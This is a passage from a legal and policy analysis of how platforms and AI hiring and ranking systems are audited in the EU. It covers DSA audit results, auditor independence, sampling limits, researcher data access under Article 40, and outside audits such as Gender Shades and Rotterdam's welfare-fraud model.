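Auditors have given most platforms negative overall opinions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the counts for the second round, and those for the first round are calculated from its percentages.

| Overall opinion | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 (Snapchat) |
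| Positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Services | 19 | 23 |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round, probably because it includes the two with no overall opinion but negative conclusions on individual duties. Temu and XNXX.com should also have published second-round reports but hadn't by December 2025.

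These opinions make compliance look worse than it is, because a single failure is enough for a negative opinion. For individual duties, 79% of second-round conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative in the first round. Platforms most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of conclusions were negative.

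A "negative" result also covers failures that vary widely in severity. Google (2025) published an audit report on Google Play that separates full non-compliance from partial compliance and marks partial failures that Google has since fixed.

For recommender systems, between 13% and 25% of first-round conclusions were negative, depending on the rule, and none were negative in the second round. The platforms may have improved, or the auditors may have become easier to satisfy. KPMG's figures don't show which explanation is right, because auditors used different methods and often didn't say what they were. KPMG also has an interest in the answer, since it carries out some of these audits.

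Three accounting firms did 17 of the 19 first-round audits:

| Firm | Services audited in the first round | How it chose samples |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Apple's App Store, five Google services, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat | Usually 25 cases |
| Deloitte | Booking.com, LinkedIn, Bing, Zalando | Statistical models or the auditor's judgement |
| KPMG | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok | Random, with more cases where the risk was higher |
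| FTI Consulting | X | Random |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Non-statistical |

The third round of reports was out by 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library that their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built because the reports are long and hard to follow.

### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting was the only firm in the first round to give negative conclusions on the management of systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, moderation and advertising. X also said it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never produced the document.

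X refused to follow the recommendations. It argued that the Commission was already investigating these duties and might disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the next audit, and BDO followed its industry group's advice to give no conclusion, in many cases, on a duty the Commission is investigating. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the same group.

The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. This is a weak reason for silence, because auditors always work with incomplete evidence, and under the DSA they can demand all the data they need from the platform. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits such blanket refusals.

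X broke no rule by changing auditors, and some other audit laws require companies to do so regularly. There is no evidence that BDO altered a finding to please X. But X could predict from the group's published advice that BDO would stay silent on the duties where FTI had been most critical. A ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because a platform can still reward a convenient auditor by hiring it again. Plants in the Gujarat pollution experiment couldn't do this because the researchers assigned the auditors.

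The number of negative opinions is some evidence that auditors do not depend completely on their clients. However, most of the failures were easy to document, such as late notices and missing data. Auditors have been much more hesitant about systemic risks. In the second round, they gave an unqualified positive conclusion on the main risk-assessment duty in 32% of cases, added comments in 45%, and reached no conclusion in 18%.

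The investigations have also made the overall opinions inconsistent. KPMG notes that X received no negative conclusion on any duty in the second round but got a negative overall opinion because of the many investigations. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. X's result is hard to reconcile with the Delegated Regulation, which calls for a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative.

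### Who decides what counts as compliance

Under the recitals, auditors should base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses. LinkedIn could therefore choose its own limit for the gap between men's and women's scores, as a provider can when it assesses its own system under the AI Act. An auditor who thought the limit too generous could say so in a comment and still give a conclusion of "positive with comments". She could also argue that the limit doesn't reduce the risk effectively, which she is meant to assess under the regulation, but she would have to decide what "effective" means. EU law can leave this much discretion to a private audit firm because the firm's opinion isn't binding.

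Even a single firm, EY, has interpreted the same phrase differently for different platforms. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. EY relied on users' stated ages for Facebook and Instagram, but referred to various data sources for YouTube.

DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem with influencers' duty to disclose advertising. All eight platforms it compared passed, although their auditors understood the duty differently. On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked procedures. A platform must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Albert describes three audits in which the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

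When it adopted the Delegated Regulation, the European Commission argued that flexible rules would allow good practices to develop. This was reasonable in 2023, when nobody had carried out such an audit. Solarova and colleagues also warn that rigid standards might not suit very different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. The Commission has since issued some benchmarks, including its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which KPMG expects to become the main yardstick for that duty. After three rounds of audits, the Commission should know enough to set minimum testing requirements for other duties, such as how many simulated accounts auditors must use to check a recommender setting.

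### What a sample of 25 can show

If EY checks 25 cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 11%. One failure among 40 cases gives almost the same limit, which may explain why EY adds 15 cases after finding a failure. For a platform that handles a million reports of illegal content, an 11% failure rate would mean 110,000 mistakes.

EY's report on Snapchat set the threshold for a material error at 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that, an auditor needs 59 cases without a failure. If a process fails 5% of the time, a check of 25 cases has a 28% chance of finding no failures. Deloitte checked only 16 notices at Zalando, so even a perfect result would not rule out a failure rate of up to about 17% at the same confidence level, unless Zalando had received very few notices.

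Auditors can reply that they don't rely on samples alone, and that samples this small are normal for checking internal controls. A few cases may be enough if software sends the same confirmation to everyone who reports a post. But this argument is much weaker for recommendations or rankings, which differ between people, languages and histories. In the matched-CV example, even 240 pairs would have missed a real gap of 4 percentage points in the shortlist, so 25 pairs would be almost useless for detecting a gap of that size.

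Sekwenz and colleagues recommend choosing the sampling method to fit each risk, for example by drawing separate samples for different languages and types of content. At least two people would then classify each item using written legal criteria, and a group of experts would settle disagreements. This would cost far more than checking 25 cases, but it would show how often a platform makes mistakes and which users those mistakes affect.

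Checking platforms' published figures is difficult too. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

### The Commission's own investigations

The Commission uses the audits as one of several sources of information. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the Commission and national regulators used the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks.

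The Commission can also collect its own evidence, even before it opens formal proceedings. Article 69 of the DSA lets its inspectors enter a platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of the platform's algorithms. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms and make the platform retain documents. Under both articles, it can bring in auditors it has appointed. If LinkedIn's yearly audit never tested the ranking system, the Commission could order access and have its own auditor upload the matched CVs, which would be a third-party audit, unlike the yearly one.

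The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If it finds a breach of the special rules for very large services, Article 75 requires the platform to submit an action plan to remedy the breach. The plan must include another independent audit and name the auditor and the method, and the Commission can reject an inadequate plan. The Commission therefore has some influence over the choice of auditor, which it lacks in the yearly audits.

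Investigations are slow, however. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG. It had concluded three, two with binding commitments and the third, in December 2025, with a €120 million fine for X for breaching transparency duties. The Commission had not yet decided whether X had also broken the risk-management rules, more than a year after FTI's negative conclusions.

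### AI systems inside platforms

The AI Office supervises AI systems that are part of designated platforms. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the "first point of entry" for examining these systems is the DSA's risk assessments, risk-reduction measures and audits. To examine LinkedIn's ranking system, for example, officials would start by reading what LinkedIn and its auditor had written about it. The AI Office could still investigate under the AI Act afterwards.

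This order can save LinkedIn from answering the same questions twice, but the audit may contain little that the AI Office can use. The auditor checks compliance with the DSA, so a positive conclusion doesn't show that the training data meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The report may also be out of date. For example, Google's second audit covered June 2024 to May 2025, and platforms published that round of reports in late 2025. If LinkedIn had replaced the scoring model since the audited period, the AI Office would have good reason to test the new one without waiting for the next audit.

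The DSA also restricts the reuse of evidence, much as Article 75a of the AI Act does. Under Article 79 of the DSA, information that the Commission obtains through requests, interviews and inspections may be used only for the purposes of the DSA. If DSA inspectors copied LinkedIn's score logs, the AI Office couldn't use them to prove a breach of the AI Act, even though both teams work for the Commission. It would have to request the logs again under its own powers.

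What the inspectors found might still justify that second request. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission couldn't use information from one investigation as evidence for a different purpose, but could open a new inquiry to verify that information. The Court might well apply the same reasoning here.

Either team can read the published audit reports without these complications. But the public versions omit confidential annexes, and Solarova and colleagues note that these contain the detailed technical procedures. An official who wants to know how many CVs LinkedIn's auditor tested might have to ask for the full report.

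## Audits by researchers, journalists and affected people

An outsider who distrusts LinkedIn's yearly audit can't demand its confidential annexes, but she can try to test the ranking system herself. EU law neither gives people a general right to do this without the company's consent nor generally forbids it. Whether her test is lawful depends mainly on how she gets access, whose data she uses and what she copies.

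### Two forms of audit

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, describe two forms of audit. In a "Bobby" audit, named after British constables, the auditor checks a precise rule. If a flight search site says it sorts flights by price, one expensive flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor has no precise rule to check. She collects many inputs and outputs, uses them to train an imitation of the algorithm, called a surrogate, and studies that. She might discover that the site favours one airline.

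The matched-CV protocol is a Bobby audit because it checks a stated limit of 1 point. In a Sherlock audit of the same system, the auditor could send thousands of varied CVs, train a model to predict their scores, and look for whatever lowers them. She might find a penalty for career breaks that she hadn't thought to test for.

Le Merrer and colleagues consider Bobby audits easier to use in court but riskier for the auditor, because they associate Bobby audits with real people's data and Sherlock audits with invented inputs. But a Bobby audit can also use invented inputs. An auditor who writes her own CVs can check a precise rule without using anyone's personal data, which is legally the safest way to audit the ranking system.

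### Terms of service

The licence for the ranking system may well forbid automated queries, invented applicants or publishing test results. If the auditor breaches it, the provider can close her account and perhaps sue her, though it would normally have to show a loss to get damages. An employer that lent her its account may also be in breach. An auditor who instead sends invented applications to employers has no contract with the provider, but she sees only invitations and rejections.

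A company can stop an audit without going to court. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on from AlgorithmWatch that recorded what Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook, Instagram's owner, objected that the project breached its terms, and AlgorithmWatch ended it. An EU directive that member states had to implement by May 2026 offers some protection against such pressure. It lets courts quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded lawsuits against people who speak out on matters of public interest. But it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, and it would not block a well-founded contract claim.

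Terms of service can bind an auditor even if the company has no intellectual property to protect. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website against its terms. The Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, the Database Directive doesn't limit what the owner may forbid by contract. The directive guarantees some minimum rights only to lawful users of protected databases.

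### Computer-misuse law

Under a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, member states must criminalise intentional access without right if the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. A recital says that breaching terms of service shouldn't lead to criminal liability if the breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. An auditor who uploads CVs through her own account is therefore fairly safe under this directive.

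National laws can be stricter. French law punishes anyone who fraudulently enters or stays in a computer system. In 2015 France's highest court upheld the conviction of a blogger who had found a public agency's documents through a search engine, realised that they should have been password-protected, and downloaded them anyway. An auditor who came across the ranking system's unprotected score logs should therefore report the fault instead of copying the logs. If the provider closes her account, opening another under a false name would also be much harder to defend than the original test.

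### Databases, copyright and the right to test

The database right lets a company stop others from copying all or a substantial part of a database if the company has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the data. But in a 2004 case about lists of racehorses, the Court of Justice held that investment in *creating* data doesn't count. The ranking system creates its scores, so the provider probably has no database right over the 24,000 scores that the auditor collects.

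Scraping job advertisements is less clearly allowed, because a job site does invest in collecting them. In *CV-Online Latvia* (2021), a case about a search engine for job advertisements, the Court held that the owner can object only if the copying threatens its chance of recovering that investment. A study of biased wording in advertisements is unlikely to do that.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive also allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts and data. Research organisations may copy protected material for scientific research if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't take this right away. Journalists and campaign groups usually have to rely on a weaker exception, which doesn't apply if a website's owner has expressly reserved its rights. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the research exception doesn't cover an auditor who gained access unlawfully.

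The Software Directive comes closest to granting a right to audit. Someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works while running it, and any contract term to the contrary is void. This would clearly help an auditor with a licensed copy on her own computer. But the ranking system runs on the provider's servers, and a customer who uses it through a browser arguably has no copy. The legislature could remove this doubt by extending the right to software that people use remotely.

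Trade secrets law similarly lets people learn a secret by testing a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to, which a licence may impose. The law also has exceptions for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. A Sherlock audit is more likely to cause a dispute, because an accurate surrogate could serve as a cheap copy of the product. The auditor would be wise to publish her findings without releasing the surrogate.

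### Personal data

The GDPR hardly affects tests with invented CVs, but it applies if an auditor collects real ones from the web. She then needs a legal basis, must usually inform the people concerned, and must keep their data secure. Le Merrer and colleagues warn that a judge might refuse to consider results from CVs the auditor had no right to use. French criminal law also punishes collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means with up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

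The GDPR requires member states to make exceptions where journalism or academic expression needs them. These exceptions vary between countries, so journalists working together across borders may have to follow the strictest law that applies to any of them.

### Whether a court will accept the result

National law mostly determines which evidence a court may consider. Le Merrer and colleagues explain that French judges have traditionally rejected unfairly obtained evidence, but may accept it if it was necessary and proportionate. France's highest court confirmed this approach for civil cases in December 2023. A court is therefore unlikely to accept scores that an auditor obtained by breaking into a server if she could have obtained them through an ordinary account.

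After admitting the evidence, a court decides how much weight to give it. Le Merrer and colleagues think the results of a Bobby audit should count as much as the same results gathered by hand, because anyone can repeat the query. They expect conclusions from a surrogate to carry less weight, since the surrogate might differ from the real system.

This distinction is less clear for the ranking system. A single misplaced flight proves that a site doesn't sort by price, but showing an average gap of 1.4 points takes statistics, even though no surrogate is involved. The auditor also chose the 1-point limit herself, and the company can dispute it. She can address the statistical difficulty by publishing her data and having an independent expert repeat some of the uploads.

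She may not be able to sue, because courts usually require a claimant to have a personal stake. Inventing an applicant doesn't solve this, because the Court of Justice held in *Kratzer* (2016) that EU equality law doesn't protect someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation. A real rejected applicant could use the test results to help shift the burden of proof to the employer. An equality body or association may also be able to sue. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian equality body sued a company whose director had said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants, and the Court held that discrimination doesn't require an identifiable victim.

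Outside auditors get little protection from retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who learned of a breach in a work-related context, which excludes most researchers. It also covers job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, so a genuine applicant could be better protected than a professor who tested the same system.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two rights to data from very large platforms and search engines, both for studying systemic risks in the EU.

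| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Researchers free of commercial interests, including those at nonprofit organisations | Vetted researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who handles the request | The platform | A national regulator, which then orders the platform to give access |
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Recommendation histories, internal documents |
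| Use for a ranking system on LinkedIn | Very little, because scores aren't public | Real applicants' scores, if the regulator considers them necessary |

A newspaper can't become a vetted researcher on its own, but a journalist can work with a university. Hartmann and colleagues wanted the rules to explicitly include campaign groups and investigative journalists. A recital of the DSA partly does this for campaign groups, because it says research organisations can include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research to support a public-interest mission.

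The regulator that decides is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the platform is established, which for LinkedIn is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria. Besides affiliation and independence from commercial interests, applicants must show that:

- they have disclosed their funding
- they can keep the data secure and confidential
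- they need the data they request, for the period they request
- the research will help people understand systemic risks or the measures against them
- they will publish the results free of charge

Internal data became available only after the Commission adopted a delegated act in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The act created an online portal where researchers, platforms and regulators handle requests, and it lists examples of data researchers can request, including the results of platforms' own A/B tests (EUR-Lex). The coordinator has 80 working days to decide on a request. If it approves, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must suggest an alternative.

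Article 40 of the DSA gives vetted researchers access to data, but it doesn't oblige a platform to run a new experiment. A researcher could ask LinkedIn for scores broken down by sex but couldn't make it accept 80 uploads. She should also ask for totals for each group, because the DSA expects platforms to anonymise or pseudonymise individual records where the research allows it, which introduces the distortions that Zaccour and colleagues found.

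### How requests have fared

The first requests for data went slowly. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a request they made with a colleague to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and asked for public posts and internal data, such as reported content and guidelines for moderators. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria.

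Some of the reasons were formal. The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove their status because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. Other reasons were substantive, such as data security and why they needed so much data. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

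Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They advise researchers to treat a request as a legal procedure involving the whole university, including its lawyers and its data protection and security officers. Strict checks are reasonable for data this sensitive, but they favour rich universities. A small institute may not have a lawyer to spare for an application that could fail. People who suspect that a hiring system has rejected them unfairly will need a university to investigate their question.

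Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. A law firm's article on Mondaq explains that even after approval, a platform can challenge the Irish regulator's order through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, within tight time limits.

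Researchers have been able to request public data for longer, with mixed results. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data.

From January 2027, researchers will be able to use Article 40 for ChatGPT too. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller noted that ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the DSA has no category for very large AI platforms. Researchers who want records of conversations without a web search therefore face the same uncertainty as OpenAI's auditor.

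### Enforcement against platforms

The Commission enforces Article 40 against platforms that refuse access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. The Commission objected that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect this data themselves, for example by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. A platform therefore can't use its terms of service to override a right that the DSA grants. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 and called it a secret censorship ruling.

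In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to implement it, as Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports. X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the case on X's side. The Commission has also accepted AliExpress's binding commitments on researchers' access. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard to get.

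If a platform turns a researcher away, she may not be able to wait for the Commission, especially if she is studying an election. She could try suing the platform, but Peers notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

### The missing right in the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A vetted researcher can request the ranking system's scores if LinkedIn uses it, but has no such right if 500 employers use the same system on their own websites. Hartmann and colleagues call this a regulatory gap. They want all researchers to have at least black-box access without formal vetting, and vetted researchers to have broader access. They also want legal protection for researchers who carry out audits in the public interest.

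They argue that a company that checks itself has little reason to look for every harm, and that auditors who follow a fixed standard may miss problems the standard doesn't cover. Their evidence includes *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of three commercial products that identified a person's sex from a photograph. Le Merrer and colleagues report that accuracy was 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points lower for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points lower for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. The US standards agency had not measured such differences in its regular tests of face recognition. Several products improved after the audit. The two researchers who ran it needed only commercial access to the products and a balanced set of photographs.

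Without a right of access, researchers depend on the company's goodwill. For example, the American company pymetrics let researchers audit its software for screening job candidates. According to Hartmann and colleagues, critics claimed that the company had funded the auditors and narrowed the audit's scope.

There are several objections to a right of access:

- Outsiders may lack the skill or money to do the work properly.
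- They may leak trade secrets or personal data.
- They may try many measures and publish only the most alarming one.
- Legislators may leave the work to researchers and affected people instead of paying public authorities to do it.

Hartmann and colleagues answer the second objection with confidentiality agreements and secure access. They answer the third by saying that other researchers could quickly check the result, and that civil society groups wouldn't want to ruin their reputations. This is too optimistic, because others can check a result only if they get access too, and an alarming finding can bring a campaign group publicity and donations. Requiring auditors to register their hypothesis and the measure they will use before the test would be a better safeguard. The last objection supports funding public authorities properly, but it is a weak reason to exclude researchers.

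The number of companies is a bigger difficulty. The DSA's access rules cover about 25 very large services, most of them owned by rich companies. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover far more providers, including start-ups that couldn't handle dozens of requests for training data. A narrower right would avoid most of this problem. For example, a market surveillance authority could approve a researcher's test plan, and the provider would have to give her a free account for a fixed number of uploads. The provider of the ranking system would lose some computing time but wouldn't have to hand over code, weights or applicants' data.

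### What one applicant can find out

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a job applicant the right to her own data, which should include her score, and to information about the logic of a decision. The second right applies only if a company makes a significant decision solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If a ranking system places an applicant so low that no recruiter opens her CV, she therefore has a good argument that her score counts as an automated decision.

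In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the phone-contract case, the Court also said that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the ranking system, the employer might do a small sensitivity analysis of the applicant's CV and tell her that two more years of experience would have raised her score from 57 to 64.

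Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from employers and other deployers of most Annex III systems. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies when a human makes the final decision, so an applicant could use it even if a recruiter read her CV before rejecting her. She probably can't use it until the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, and then only if the system isn't exempt because of its age.

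Even 1,000 such explanations wouldn't amount to an audit. Each explanation covers one CV, and the company produces it without letting anyone test it. The employer could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that more experience would have helped, even if the system also gave women lower scores than men with the same experience. The people who ask for explanations also differ from those who don't, so they aren't a representative sample of applicants.

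### Pooling requests

Applicants can overcome part of this problem by requesting their own scores and giving them to a trade union or researcher. Suppose 150 women and 150 men do so, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error for the gap between the averages would be:

1.96 × 15 × √(2/150) = about 3.4 points either way

This margin is too wide to detect a gap of 1.4 points. The union would need about 1,700 people in each group to reduce it to 1 point, and even then the result would describe only the people who took part.

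Pooled explanations could be more useful than pooled scores. If 200 women each learned how their score would change without their career break, the union would have 200 matched comparisons on real CVs. But the Court said only that this kind of information might be a sufficient explanation. It did not say that applicants can choose which detail the company changes, and the union would have to trust the company to calculate the results honestly.

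In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign, which AlgorithmWatch helped to run, encouraged Germans to request their credit records and donate them for analysis, and a few thousand people did. Journalists used the records to show that SCHUFA gave some people poor ratings although it held nothing negative about them. They couldn't tell how common this was, because the donors weren't representative of the population.

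Companies may object that such requests abuse a right meant to protect privacy. Uber made this argument when drivers wanted data that their union could use, and an Amsterdam court rejected it in 2021. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that people don't have to give reasons for requesting their data. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. The rule could discourage pooled requests unless it exempted people checking whether a system discriminates.

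### What outsiders have achieved in Europe

**Facebook's job advertisements.** In the test behind the Dutch equality ruling against Meta, described earlier, Global Witness didn't ask Facebook to target either sex, and it used the audience figures that Facebook gives every advertiser. This was close to a Bobby audit, because the norm came from equality law. In October 2025 France's Defender of Rights, a public body that handles discrimination complaints, also found Facebook's system discriminatory and recommended changes. Neither the Dutch nor the French body could force Meta to change the system. The tests also couldn't show how much of the difference between the numbers of men and women who saw each ad came from Facebook's predictions and how much from users' own behaviour, though Meta was far better placed to find out.

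In a 2025 study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Journalists graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

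Journalists are well qualified to check answers about the news, but their employers compete with these assistants for audiences and so have an interest in the result. Graders from outside the broadcasters would have made the study more convincing. The broadcasters used the results to campaign for stricter rules and published advice for developers. They had no clear legal claim, because EU law doesn't require a chatbot's answers about the news to be correct. Now that ChatGPT has been designated, OpenAI's auditor could also compare such results with what the company says about risks to public debate.

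Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work, partly to decide who would get which support. Hartmann and colleagues note that the researchers who audited it had only documents, including a published formula for one version of the model. In that formula, being a woman lowered the estimated chance, and caring for others lowered it further, but only for women. The formula showed the use of sex as directly as any output test could have. But without access to the model, the researchers couldn't check whether the documents were accurate or how the whole system treated real people. The data protection authority stopped the system in 2020. A court lifted the ban later that year, and a higher court overturned that decision in 2023.

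From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model, its code and its training data, partly through freedom-of-information requests. The model scored people on 315 characteristics, including caseworkers' subjective impressions, and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

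The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could test it on as many invented people as they liked, changing one characteristic at a time. In 2023 they reported that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. The model was no longer in use, so the city couldn't alter its answers for the test, but the findings also came too late for people the city had already investigated.

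Freedom-of-information laws mainly apply to public bodies. If a city council used the ranking system, journalists could ask it for the contract, the cut-off and anonymised scores. The provider's model would be much harder to get, and the council may never have had it. Journalists couldn't use these laws to get anything from a private employer.
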